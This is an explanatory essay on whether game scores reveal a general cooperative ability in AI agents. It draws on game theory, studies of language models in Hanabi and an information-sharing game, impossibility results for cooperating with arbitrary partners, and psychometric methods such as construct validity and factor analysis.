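# Is there a general cooperative ability in AI agents that games can measure?

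## What a general cooperative ability would be

Researchers often study cooperation between AI agents by having them play games in which they can earn more points together than apart. An agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. People tend to take a high score as a sign that an agent is good at cooperating, much as they take a high mark in a mental test as a sign of intelligence. This assumes that the score reflects some stable property of the agent, which would also raise its scores in other games and with other partners. Such a property would be a general cooperative ability, but it is not obvious that AI agents have one.

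Two language models from 2025, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, illustrate the difficulty because each outperformed the other in one of two cooperative games. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, had 17 models play Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. With a minimal prompt, o3 scored higher than every other model, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, in teams of two, three and four. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tested both models in a game where ten agents hold different pieces of information and each completes tasks by asking the others for the pieces it lacks. An agent loses nothing by sending a piece. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% of the tasks possible with perfect play, and o3 completed 17%.

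A single reversal is weak evidence against a general ability. Suppose that, over many agents, scores in two games follow a normal distribution and correlate at 0.5, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. About one pair of agents in three will then swap places between the games. At a correlation of 0.8, about one pair in five will. So neither the o3 case nor an agent that wins both games can settle whether a general ability exists. That requires results from many agents, games and partners.

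### Skill, willingness and the partner

An agent can score badly because it lacks skill, because it is unwilling to help, or because its partner gives it no chance to cooperate. Two small games show the differences. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) gives the payoffs below. Both players choose at the same time, and the first number in each cell goes to the player who picks the row.

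| Stag hunt | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hunt hare | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

| Prisoner's dilemma | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the stag hunt, both players do best when both hunt stag, but hunting stag alone earns nothing. If a player thinks the partner will hunt stag with probability *p*, hunting stag earns 4*p* on average and hunting hare earns 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1. Stag is the better choice whenever *p* is above one half. Neither player has to make a sacrifice, but each has to predict the other's choice or lead the other to expect stag. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) point out in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that knowing the payoffs is not enough here, because both stag–stag and hare–hare are stable. The problem goes away if one player can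 say "stag" and be understood.

Predicting the partner's move does not help in the prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the partner does, a player who cooperates in a single round gives up the 1 extra point from defecting so that the partner gets 3 more.

The stag hunt mainly tests cooperative ability, which is how well an agent achieves available joint gains with others. The one-round prisoner's dilemma tests cooperative disposition, which is how willing an agent is to bear a cost that benefits others, regardless of its skill. "Willing" here refers only to a pattern of behaviour. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* makes the same distinction between what a system can do and what it tends to do.

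The games in the two tables also differ in how far the players' interests agree. In a common-interest game, such as Hanabi, all players receive the same payoff, so their only problem is to coordinate. In a mixed-motive game, such as the prisoner's dilemma, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The stag hunt is almost a common-interest game, but not strictly one, because a player who hunts stag alone gets 0 while the partner gets 3.

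A single score often mixes ability and disposition. When the prisoner's dilemma is repeated over many rounds, a purely self-interested agent may cooperate because it has the skill to foresee retaliation. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* warns that agents may also look cooperative by accident because they are too weak to pursue their own goals, and that in complicated games cooperativeness is hard to distinguish from general reasoning.

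Yadav and colleagues separated cooperation from competence in their information game. In one condition, the system sent out every useful request automatically, so an agent could fall short only in answering. In the other, the system answered every request truthfully, so an agent could fall short only in asking for pieces of information and handing in finished tasks. o3 reached 95% of perfect play when answering was automated and 15% when requesting was automated. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller Google model, showed the opposite pattern, with 26% and 86% respectively. Spelling out the procedure roughly doubled the output of models that lacked competence, while a small bonus for sharing helped models that had not been sending information.

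The split is imperfect. OpenAI's o3-mini answered 95% of requests in the ordinary game and reached half of perfect play, but it fell to 17% when the system made the requests. Unwillingness alone does not explain why a model would do worse with less to do. Perhaps the large number of automatic requests changed its behaviour. Still, o3's 95% makes it very hard to attribute that model's result to misunderstanding the task.

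An agent's score also depends on its partner. In a stag hunt with someone who always hunts hare, an agent can earn at most 1 point, so a skilled player who works this out scores the same as one who hunts hare out of habit. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, argue more generally that cooperation depends both on whether agents want it and on whether conditions such as communication, reputation or binding commitments are in place. They add that different motives can produce identical behaviour. For example, an agent might help its copy out of concern for the group or because copies share its goals. If the copy's reward is opposed to its own, an agent with the first motive should go on helping, while one with the second should stop. They also found that the framing of a task could dramatically change the behaviour of current models, which makes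 it harder to treat disposition as a stable trait.

### Agent, team and pair

A score in a cooperative game comes from a group, so crediting it to one member takes an extra step. Write *s*(A, B, G) for the score when agents A and B play game G. Agent A's individual ability would show in the average of *s* over many partners B and many games G. The ability of A and B as a fixed team would show in their scores together across many games. The pair's specific contribution is the part of the score that remains after accounting for how well A and B each do with others. If both average 10 points with other partners in a game but score 20 together, the extra points depend on the match between them.

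Agents that train together often become suited to each other's habits. Some Hanabi agents that trained together came to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, which no outsider would guess. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained agents to play a cooking game with copies of themselves. The agents did very well with those copies and far worse with a program that imitated recorded human play.

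Playing with copies of oneself is called self-play, and playing with agents that were trained separately is called cross-play. The hardest case is zero-shot coordination, which means cooperating with a partner one has never trained or practiced with. The o3 and Gemini scores given earlier both come from self-play, so they compare a team of o3s with a team of Geminis, and an agent may understand its own copy more easily than it understands other agents. Ramesh and colleagues also mixed models in Hanabi, and the mixed teams scored between the weaker and the stronger model's self-play scores. That is what one would expect if each player contributed a skill of its own, at least in this game.

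### The agents, the games and the ratings

Most of the evidence concerns two kinds of agent. The first is trained by reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts so that actions that led to reward become more likely. The result is a policy, a rule that links what the agent observes to what it does. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn this way in a shared environment. They usually start with no prior training, so their abilities come entirely from the games and partners they train with.

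A language-model agent consists of a model trained on a great deal of text and the scaffolding its developers add, which is the prompts and code that describe the situation, store memories and turn the model's output into moves. An agent's score in a game reflects both, and changing the scaffolding can change how models rank. When Ramesh and colleagues gave their Hanabi players strategic advice and a list of the cards each player could be holding, xAI's Grok-3-mini took the lead from o3 in teams of three and four.

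A handful of games recur in the research:

- In Hanabi a team of two to five builds five coloured stacks of cards, each in order from 1 to 5. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) sets out the scoring: one point per card placed correctly, for a maximum of 25. Three mistakes end the game.
- Overcooked is a video game about a shared kitchen. In the simplified version that Carroll and colleagues built, two players put onions in a pot, wait for the soup and serve it, and every soup earns both of them the same reward.
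- Melting Pot is a large collection of small simulated worlds, most of them mixed-motive. Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022), in *Melting Pot 2.0*, describe more than 50 substrates, each the rules and setting of a game, and more than 250 scenarios, each a substrate with a particular set of co-players. The score is the average reward of the agents under test, without that of the unfamiliar co-players around them.
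- Concordia does something similar in words. Language-model agents haggle over fruit, organise a strike or negotiate an alliance between villages, and a further language model acts as game master and decides what happens.
- Short economic games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, consist of a few choices with stated payoffs. In a public goods game each player decides how much to pay into a pot that benefits everybody.

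Points in one game do not convert into points in another, so some researchers use Elo ratings, which come from chess. A player rated *d* points above another is expected to win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their matches, or about 64% for a lead of 100 points. After each match the winner's rating rises and the loser's falls, by more when the result was a surprise.

A rating holds only for the group of players that produced it. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) used Elo to rate the entries to a contest in two rounds. In the first round, the leader had 1588 points and the fourth-placed agent had 1564, which implies that the leader would come out ahead in 53% of comparisons between them. When the six finalists then played with one another, the agent that had been fourth won with 1561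 and the former leader came last with 1433, which lowers the former leader's implied share to 32%. (Three other ranking methods put the former leader fourth of the six, so its exact place is uncertain, but all of them agree on the winner.) Elo also gives every player a single number even if one number describes the player poorly, so an Elo table is not evidence that one general ability exists.

### Four possible answers

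The strongest claim is that cooperative ability is a single general trait. Smith and colleagues come close to defining this trait when they describe cooperative intelligence as an agent's success in achieving mutual gains across a wide range of environments and co-players. But this definition only describes an average, and one can average even unrelated results, such as a person's scores in chess and running. For the average to reflect a trait, agents that do well in one cooperative game must tend to do well in the others, with strangers as well as with copies of themselves. Psychologists have proposed a factor of this kind for human groups, called the c factor. The pattern would also have to remain after correcting for how well the agents do tasks alone.

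Cooperative ability may instead be several separate traits. Dafoe and colleagues list understanding others, communicating, making commitments and building institutions as distinct requirements of cooperation. The Cooperative AI Foundation's list of relevant properties has five clusters, one of which covers motives such as altruism and spite. If the traits are separate, scores on games that depend on persuasion should correlate with each other, as should scores on games that depend on keeping promises, with only weak correlations between the two groups. The simplest version has just two traits, ability and disposition. The information game results hint at this split, since competence and cooperation scores correlate at about −0.2 across the eight models that Yadav and colleagues tested, but eight models are far too few to settle the matter.

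Cooperative scores may just measure general capability. If so, scores would correlate across games, but the correlation would vanish after controlling for how well the agents perform alone. Hanabi gives this view some support, since models trained to reason at length mostly scored above 13 points and the others below 10. In the information game, Yadav and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.16 between performance and a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between models' answers. This is weak evidence against the view, because with eight models, a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8 would fit the result. *CooperBench* (2026) reports that coding agents working together did much worse than one agent with the same total workload. This shows that working together adds difficulties of its own, but not whether the agents that program best alone are also the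 best teammates.

Finally, each score may reflect little besides skill at that particular game. Scores on different games should then be almost uncorrelated, and training on one game should not improve play in another. Specialised Hanabi programs fit this description, since the best of them reach about 24 out of 25 points in two-player self-play but do markedly worse in larger teams or with unfamiliar partners.

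The answer may differ between kinds of agent. A program that has only played Hanabi has had little chance to acquire a general ability, whereas a language model's play in every game draws on the same broad training.

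## Theory: can one agent cooperate well with everyone?

A definition of general cooperative ability has to settle which games and which partners count. Smith and colleagues based theirs on a definition of machine intelligence from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. Legg and Hutter imagine placing an agent π in every environment μ that a computer could simulate, provided the total reward cannot exceed 1, and adding up the results:

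Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here V(π, μ) is the reward agent π can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight. Legg and Hutter justify this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because it can only play chess.

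Smith and colleagues add co-players, and their scenarios come in two modes. In resident mode, most players are copies of the agent under test. In visitor mode, most are background players. The score s(G, π) in a scenario G is the share of all players who follow jointly cooperative strategies. Smith and colleagues focus on scenarios in which the agent can reach its own goals only by finding mutual gains. A selfish but skilled agent would cooperate in these scenarios too, so the score stays close to a measure of ability. A one-round prisoner's dilemma does not qualify, because each player always does better by defecting.

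To get a single number for an agent, one has to add up its scores with some weight w for each scenario:

C(π) = Σ_G w(G) · s(G, π)

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2014) had already defined a similar sum in *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests*. It has separate weights for the environments, the line-ups of other agents and the agent's position. They call social intelligence a relative property because its value depends on these choices.

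Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of weights can almost entirely determine how agents score on the original measure. Suppose 99.9% of the weight goes to an environment where the first action determines whether every later reward is 1 or 0. Agents that happen to open with the right action then score above 0.999 and all others below 0.001, whatever else they can do. With suitable weights, any policy that a computer can run, even doing nothing, can get arbitrarily close to the top score. Leike and Hutter consider such weightings unnatural, but they also report that an earlier attempt to find a natural one failed. Favouring simple environments does not produce a broad test either. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that environments with a complexity of at most 100 bits almost completely determine the score, although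 almost all environments are more complex.

A practical test of cooperation has the same problem on a smaller scale. The Concordia contest used 14 held-out scenarios, so every other situation had a weight of zero.

### One ability or several

The weights would matter little if the same agents did well everywhere. Dafoe and colleagues give a reason to doubt that they would. They use small games to show how cooperation can fail when any one of their four requirements is missing: understanding, communication, commitment or institutions.

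Suppose two researchers are each choosing a problem to work on. One strongly prefers problem C, and the other is happy with C or D as long as they work together. If the second does not know what the first prefers, they may end up on different problems. Understanding the other's preferences is enough to prevent this. The stag hunt described earlier also calls for communication.

Talking helps less in the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Both can announce that they will drive straight on, but neither has much reason to believe the other. A driver who can credibly commit to going straight solves the problem, because the other driver's best reply is then to swerve. The prisoner's dilemma needs a commitment to cooperate if and only if the partner does, because an unconditional promise to cooperate would leave the partner free to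 defect. Institutions are rules that change the game, for example by linking it to later games. They belong to the group, so they can raise an agent's score without making the agent more capable.

Improving one capability can make cooperation harder. If two players know that a prisoner's dilemma will last exactly ten rounds, each can work out that defecting is the better choice in the last round, then in the ninth, and so on back to the first. Dafoe and colleagues note that cooperation can survive if the players' knowledge of each other's knowledge is too shallow to complete this reasoning.

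Cooperation has several components, but the abilities behind them may still be related. Human intelligence tests also contain very different tasks, yet Legg and Hutter note that standard tests measure approximately the same thing. Dafoe and colleagues themselves say that human cooperative intelligence has become increasingly general.

### An example with two moves

Even when a game requires only one skill, the ranking of agents can depend on their partners. Suppose two players choose left or right for ten rounds and both score 1 point whenever they match. They cannot talk, and their first moves are random. Consider three policies:

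- A stubborn agent repeats its first move in every round.
- A copier plays whatever its partner played in the previous round.
- A coin-flipper keeps its move after a match and switches with probability one half after a mismatch.

The expected scores are as follows.

| Agent | Stubborn partner | Copier partner | Coin-flipper partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | 5 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| Copier | 9.5 | 5 | 9.0 |
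| Coin-flipper | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |

Two stubborn agents are equally likely to match in all ten rounds or in none, so they average 5 points. A copier with a stubborn partner matches half the time in the first round and always after that, for an average of 0.5 + 9 = 9.5 points. Two copiers that start on the same side stay there and score 10. If they start on different sides, they swap sides every round, never match, and score 0. These two starts are equally likely, so two copiers also average 5.

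The coin-flipper has a one in two chance of a mismatch in the first round. After any mismatch, the chance of another in the next round is also one in two. To match a stubborn partner, the coin-flipper has to switch; to match a copier, it has to stay; and to match another coin-flipper, exactly one of the two has to switch. Each of these happens half the time. The probability that the pair is still mismatched in round *t* is therefore (1/2)^*t*, and the expected score is 10 − (1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/1024), or just over 9.

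Whether the copier or the stubborn agent cooperates better depends on their partners. If a share *q* of the partners are stubborn and the rest are copiers, the copier expects 5 + 4.5*q* points and the stubborn agent expects 9.5 − 4.5*q*, so the copier leads when *q* is above 50%. The coin-flipper is clearly more general than either. It beats both when *q* is between about 11% and 89%, so one of the specialists is the better choice only when almost all partners are of one type.

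No agent can score 9.5 with both the stubborn partner and the copier. After a mismatch in the first round, the agent cannot tell which of them it has met. If it switches sides, it matches the stubborn partner but not the copier, and if it stays, the reverse happens. It has to guess, so its average score over the two partners is at most 9.25.

A fourth policy, the detective, scores 9.25 with both stubborn agents and copiers. After a first mismatch, it switches with probability one half. If there is a second mismatch and its partner has moved, it treats the partner as a copier and stays where it is for the rest of the game. If the partner hasn't moved, it treats the partner as stubborn and joins it for the rest of the game. Two detectives have an expected score of only 7.25 together, because after a second mismatch they either both stay or both switch, and so remain mismatched. In a population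 of stubborn agents, copiers and detectives, the simpler coin-flipper does better than the detective once detectives make up more than about one eighth of the population. A method that is excellent with the partners it was designed for can therefore do worse in a slightly different population.

### When interests conflict

In mixed-motive games, the partner also determines whether an agent gains by cooperating at all. An example is ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs given earlier: 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 4 and 0 when only one player defects. The best reply to a partner who cooperates unconditionally is to defect every time. Against a reciprocator such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then repeats its partner's previous move, the best reply is to cooperate until the last round and then defect.

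An agent might try to find out which kind of partner it has. It could defect in the first round, cooperate in the second and see whether the partner retaliates. If the partner doesn't, the agent defects for the rest of the game. If the partner does, the agent keeps cooperating and stops only if the partner is still defecting in round three. The table gives the agent's own total, including against a grim partner, who cooperates until the first defection and then always defects.

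| Agent | Unconditional cooperator | Tit-for-tat | Grim partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Always defects | 40 | 13 | 13 |
| Tests, then adapts | 39 | 28 | 11 |

Testing works well with the first two partners but very badly with the third. In the left-right game a wrong guess lost one point, but here it can ruin the rest of the game.

The table also shows why an agent's own payoff is a poor measure of cooperation. Exploiting an unconditional cooperator earns the agent 40 points and the pair 40, while mutual cooperation would have earned the pair 60. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024) defines an agent's individual capability by how close it comes to the best reply to the other players' strategies. The exploiter gets the top score on this measure, which ignores cooperative disposition. The players' combined payoff is also a poor measure, because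 it rewards cooperation even when the other player always defects. Cooperating with such a player raises the total from 20 to 40, so an agent that lets itself be exploited scores highest.

### Limits on learning from any partner

Researchers have studied cooperation with unknown partners under the name ad hoc teamwork. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) defines this as collaborating with new teammates without prior coordination.

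We can judge an agent by its worst case to avoid guessing how common each type of partner is. An agent's regret with a partner is the best score any agent could get with that partner minus the agent's own score, and its worst case is its largest regret. In the left-right game, the stubborn agent's largest regret over the stubborn and copier partners is 4.5, and the coin-flipper's is 0.5. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) proves that worst-case guarantees for one set of partner scenarios carry over to scenarios close to that set, with a loss that grows with the distance from the set and with the square of the game's length.

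This removes the weights, but someone still has to decide which partners belong in the set. *ROTATE* (2025), a training method, searches for partners with whom the agent has high regret, but admits only competent ones. Without this limit, the search may find partners who do badly with everybody.

No agent can cooperate well with every possible partner. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, begin with grim partners. Suppose matching on left or right scores 2 and failing to match scores 0, but the partner also has a safe move that always scores 1. One partner plays left until the agent plays right, then plays safe forever. The other does the same with the sides reversed. Whichever side the agent plays first, it loses the chance to score 2 with one of them. The best it can guarantee is an average of 1.5 per round, by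 picking a side at random and sticking to it.

Loftin and Oliehoek's main theorem concerns forgiving partners. With such a partner, an agent that commits to one move will earn the same long-run average as if it had played that move from the start, whatever happened before. The players each have *N* moves and earn 1 point whenever their moves match. The theorem shows that for every learning algorithm there is a forgiving partner with whom it earns at least about ½((*N* − 2)/*N*)² less per round than the best fixed move would. This shortfall is 0.32 points with ten moves and approaches 0.5 as the number of moves grows.

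The proof constructs a partner that exploits the learner's weaknesses. If the learner eventually settles on one move, the partner plays at random until the learner has probably settled, then responds only to the move the learner was least likely to choose. If the learner never stops experimenting, the partner works out how long the learner is likely to stay with a move and starts matching it only after that, so the learner keeps switching just too early.

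This rules out an agent that does as well as possible with everyone, but it is weak evidence against a general ability. The partner needs complete knowledge of the learner, and if the learner is not guaranteed to settle, there may be no computer program that can play the partner's part. It is not known whether a program could learn to cooperate with all forgiving partners that are themselves programs. Learning is possible if the time needed to test a move has a fixed limit, but this condition excludes some ordinary partners, such as one who always plays the best reply to the agent's past average. If the agent has played left for a thousand rounds, it must play right for more than a thousand before that partner switches.

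Sensible partners can be just as hard to cooperate with. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024) assumes that every member of a group learns well enough to avoid large regret, and that any two members reliably reach a good outcome with each other. An outsider may still fail to cooperate with any of them. The members might open with an agreed sequence of moves, like a secret handshake, and play cautiously with anyone who gets it wrong. If they accept only one sequence of ten left-right moves, a stranger has a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing it.

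The outsider has a better chance of cooperating if it can first watch members play each other. Loftin and colleagues propose that it imitate a member just long enough to reach a good pattern of play, then commit to a strategy that leads a partner that avoids regret to keep to the pattern or move to something better. This takes far fewer observations than learning to imitate members for the whole game, which requires a number that grows exponentially with the game's length. So part of what looks like cooperative ability may be knowledge of a particular group's conventions.

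In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), the strategies that Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 most often chose for one signalling game were incompatible with each other, even though language models learn from much of the same text and so might be expected to share conventions.

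## How to test whether scores reflect one trait

No agent can cooperate well with every partner, but some may still do better than others with most partners in most games. Only data can show whether they do. Psychologists faced the same question when they began to test intelligence and personality, and AI researchers have started to borrow their methods.

### From a score to a trait

An employer can check a sales test by comparing applicants' scores with their later sales, and a correlation between the two gives the test criterion validity. A teacher can check that the words in a spelling test are a fair sample of the words the class had to learn, which gives the test content validity. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, set out the idea of construct validity for qualities that no single outcome or set of tasks defines. Cooperative ability is one of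 these qualities, because there is no agreed list of cooperative games to sample from and a team's success depends on much besides its members' ability to cooperate.

A construct is an attribute that nobody can observe directly but that should affect test scores. According to Cronbach and Meehl, it gets its meaning from the laws that connect it to other things, and they call this system of laws its nomological network. They imagine a test that correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating, but anyone who claims that the test measures anxiety has to rule out other explanations, such as academic ambition. It would help if the test also correlated with friends' ratings of how tense the students are, but not with the students' career goals.

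A network for cooperative ability would include the two earlier predictions, that high scorers in one game also do well in others and that they keep their lead over agents that perform equally well alone. It might also include the predictions that high scorers do better at real work with others, and that incentives changing only an agent's willingness to help have little effect on its measured ability.

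The prediction about incentives fails for raw scores in the information game. A small bonus for sharing raised some models' output there, so the scores partly reflect disposition.

Cronbach and Meehl give three possible explanations for a failed prediction: the test does not measure the construct, the theory is wrong, or the experiment was flawed. A researcher could defend any test by always blaming the theory or the experiment, so Cronbach and Meehl require new data after every change to the theory. For example, if scores in bargaining games are unrelated to scores in coordination games, a researcher may propose two abilities instead of one, but would need new data to confirm this because the original scores prompted the proposal.

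Researchers can also examine how test-takers arrive at their answers. If students fail a mathematics test because they misread the questions, their low scores are weak evidence of poor mathematical ability. Cronbach and Meehl also mention tests of "empathy" in which people briefly observed someone, then predicted that person's answers to a questionnaire. A mathematical analysis showed that the scores depended on several attributes of the judges that affected how they saw everyone, so a good score did not prove insight into a particular person. Cooperative games have the same weakness. If 90% of partners hunt stag, an agent that always expects stag will be right 90% of the time without paying attention to its partner.

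Cronbach and Meehl doubt that one number can usually express a test's construct validity, but they show how to put bounds on it. Suppose creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 16% (0.40 squared) of the test's reliable variance has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires creativity, then, tentatively, at least 36% of the variance is relevant. The relevant share therefore lies between 36% and 84%.

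### Two traits and two kinds of game

Two tests may correlate only because they have the same format. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treat every test as a combination of a trait and a method, and recommend measuring at least two traits by at least two methods each. The invented example below measures cooperation and planning, each with a text game and with a small simulated grid world. Agents play the cooperation games with partners and the planning games alone.

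| | Cooperation, text | Planning, text | Cooperation, grid | Planning, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation, text | (0.85) | | | |
| Planning, text | 0.45 | (0.90) | | |
| Cooperation, grid | 0.55 | 0.30 | (0.80) | |
| Planning, grid | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.40 | (0.85) |

The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, which measure how closely a test's scores agree when the test is repeated. The two cooperation games correlate at 0.55 and the two planning games at 0.60, which is evidence of convergent validity.

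For discriminant validity, the correlations between tests of the same trait in different formats (0.55 and 0.60) have to be higher than those between tests that share neither trait nor format (0.25 and 0.30). They should also be higher than the correlations between different traits within one format (0.45 and 0.40). Campbell and Fiske found that published tests often failed these comparisons. They add that the traits should be related in the same way whatever the method, but checking this takes at least three traits. The matrix also shows an effect of format, because cooperation and planning correlate at 0.45 when both games are in text but at only 0.25 or 0.30 across formats.

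Now suppose that scores on the two cooperation games correlated at 0.30 instead of 0.55. Cooperation scores in text would then correlate more strongly with planning scores in text than with cooperation scores on the grid. All the correlations would still be positive, but there would be little reason to infer a general cooperative ability.

An early test of social intelligence had a similar problem. Campbell and Fiske rearranged data from a 1936 study by the psychologist R. L. Thorndike, which compared the test with one of ordinary mental ability. Three social subtests (remembering names and faces, sense of humour, and recognising mental states) had correlations of 0.23 to 0.31 with one another and 0.29 to 0.48 with three subtests of ordinary mental ability. The data therefore did not support social intelligence as a separate dimension. None of these subtests had people work together, so the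 result does not carry over directly to cooperation, but it suggests that a test with social content may not measure a distinct social ability.

The theory determines how low the correlation with other abilities should be. Working out what a partner knows takes reasoning, so cooperation scores should correlate somewhat with reasoning scores. Campbell and Fiske require only that this correlation be lower than the correlation between two measures of the same trait. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) recommends checking that reasoning scores are uncorrelated with distinct capabilities such as social intelligence, which is too strict a test for cooperation.

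### What language-model benchmarks measure

Developers of language-model benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a scoring rule, seldom do all of this. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the articles defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. About 53% gave evidence of construct validity, and 35% compared the benchmark with others on similar subjects. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

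Several of the eight recommendations from Bean and colleagues apply directly to cooperative games. They recommend that developers measure each component of a phenomenon separately and test side skills, such as producing the required output format, on their own. About 21% of the benchmarks required a structured format, which can be hard for models in itself. They also recommend examining errors to see whether models fail for reasons unrelated to the phenomenon. In a cooperative game, this means distinguishing an agent that refuses to share from one whose message the game could not read.

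Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied the logic of Campbell and Fiske to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They labelled each benchmark with a concept, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias, and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. Two benchmarks for the same capability often agreed no better than benchmarks for different capabilities. For example, the rankings did not distinguish knowledge from reasoning. Many safety benchmarks with the same label hardly agreed, although Desai and colleagues point out that concepts such as bias may have several dimensions.

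A single benchmark's label can also be misleading. Developers often report accuracy on BBQ as a measure of social bias. One of its questions says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may pick John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

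Desai and colleagues predicted the correlation between two benchmarks from whether they shared a concept and whether they shared a format, such as multiple choice or free text graded by another model. Sharing a format had a larger coefficient (0.275) than sharing a concept (0.138). The study included only tasks that a model completes in a single reply, so it had no cooperative games. But many batteries of games for language models present every game in much the same way, and this alone could make scores correlate.

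### One factor or several

With more than a few tasks, researchers usually turn to factor analysis, which explains the correlations among many scores by a small number of unobserved variables called factors. The simplest model has one factor:

x_i = λ_i · g + e_i

Here x_i is an agent's score on task i, g is its level on the general factor, and λ_i is the task's loading, or how strongly the factor affects scores on that task. e_i covers noise and whatever is specific to the task. If the scores and the factor are standardized, and the e terms are uncorrelated with each other and with g, the correlation between two tasks is the product of their loadings. Three tasks with loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 should therefore have pairwise correlations of 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30.

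The one-trait model can be tested with any four tasks. The correlation between tasks 1 and 2 times the correlation between tasks 3 and 4 should equal the correlation between tasks 1 and 3 times the correlation between tasks 2 and 4, because both products contain the same four loadings.

Many studies instead report how much of the total variance the first factor accounts for. They often use the first principal component as that factor, meaning the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much variance as possible. Two examples show why a large share is weak evidence of a single trait. In the first, five tasks all correlate with each other at 0.28. In the second, six tasks form two clusters, such as three games of persuasion and three of keeping promises, with correlations of 0.6 within each cluster and 0.1 across clusters.

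| | Five tasks, no clusters | Six tasks, two clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Share of the first factor | 42% | 42% |
| Loading of every task on it | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Share of the second factor | 14% | 32% |

For the five tasks, the first factor accounts for (1 + 4 × 0.28)/5, or 42%, of the variance, and the other four factors account for 14% each. For the six tasks, the first factor accounts for (1 + 2 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.1)/6, also 42%. The second factor contrasts the two clusters and accounts for (1 + 2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.1)/6, or 32%.

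The first three rows alone do not distinguish the examples, and 42% is close to the share reported for the c factor in human groups. Yet in the second example, skill at persuasion barely predicts keeping promises. The test with four tasks shows the difference. If we take two tasks from each cluster, one product is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and the other is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

The 42% also overstates the general factor's share of the variance when there is only one factor. A correlation of 0.28 between every pair of tasks implies loadings of about 0.53, so the factor accounts for 28% of the variance. The principal component's share is larger because it includes some variance specific to individual tasks. Even if the five tasks were unrelated, one component would capture 20%.

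Two kinds of model allow for both a general factor and clusters. In a hierarchical model, each cluster has its own factor, and a general factor influences the cluster factors. In a bifactor model, each task depends directly on both a general factor and its cluster's factor. If we fit a bifactor model to the six tasks and assume that the general factor affects them all equally, it accounts for 10% of the variance in each task, the cluster factor for 50%, and noise and task-specific skill for 40%. The general factor is real in this case, but much weaker than one might infer from the 42%. Checking the assumption of equal influence would require at least three clusters.

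### Correlation without a common cause

Even if a single factor fits the scores perfectly, it need not correspond to a single thing inside the agent. For example, agents might have 100 small skills, such as remembering who said what, noticing a bluff or counting remaining moves, where being good at one doesn't predict being good at another. If each task draws equally on a random 28 of these skills, any two tasks will share about eight, so their scores will have a correlation of about 8/28, or roughly 0.28. The tasks would then show the correlations of the first example without any general ability.

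Separate abilities may also become correlated because they help each other develop, or because something outside the agent improves them together. For example, a company with a large budget can buy better training data for both negotiation and planning. Its models will then lead in both, even if the two abilities have nothing else in common.

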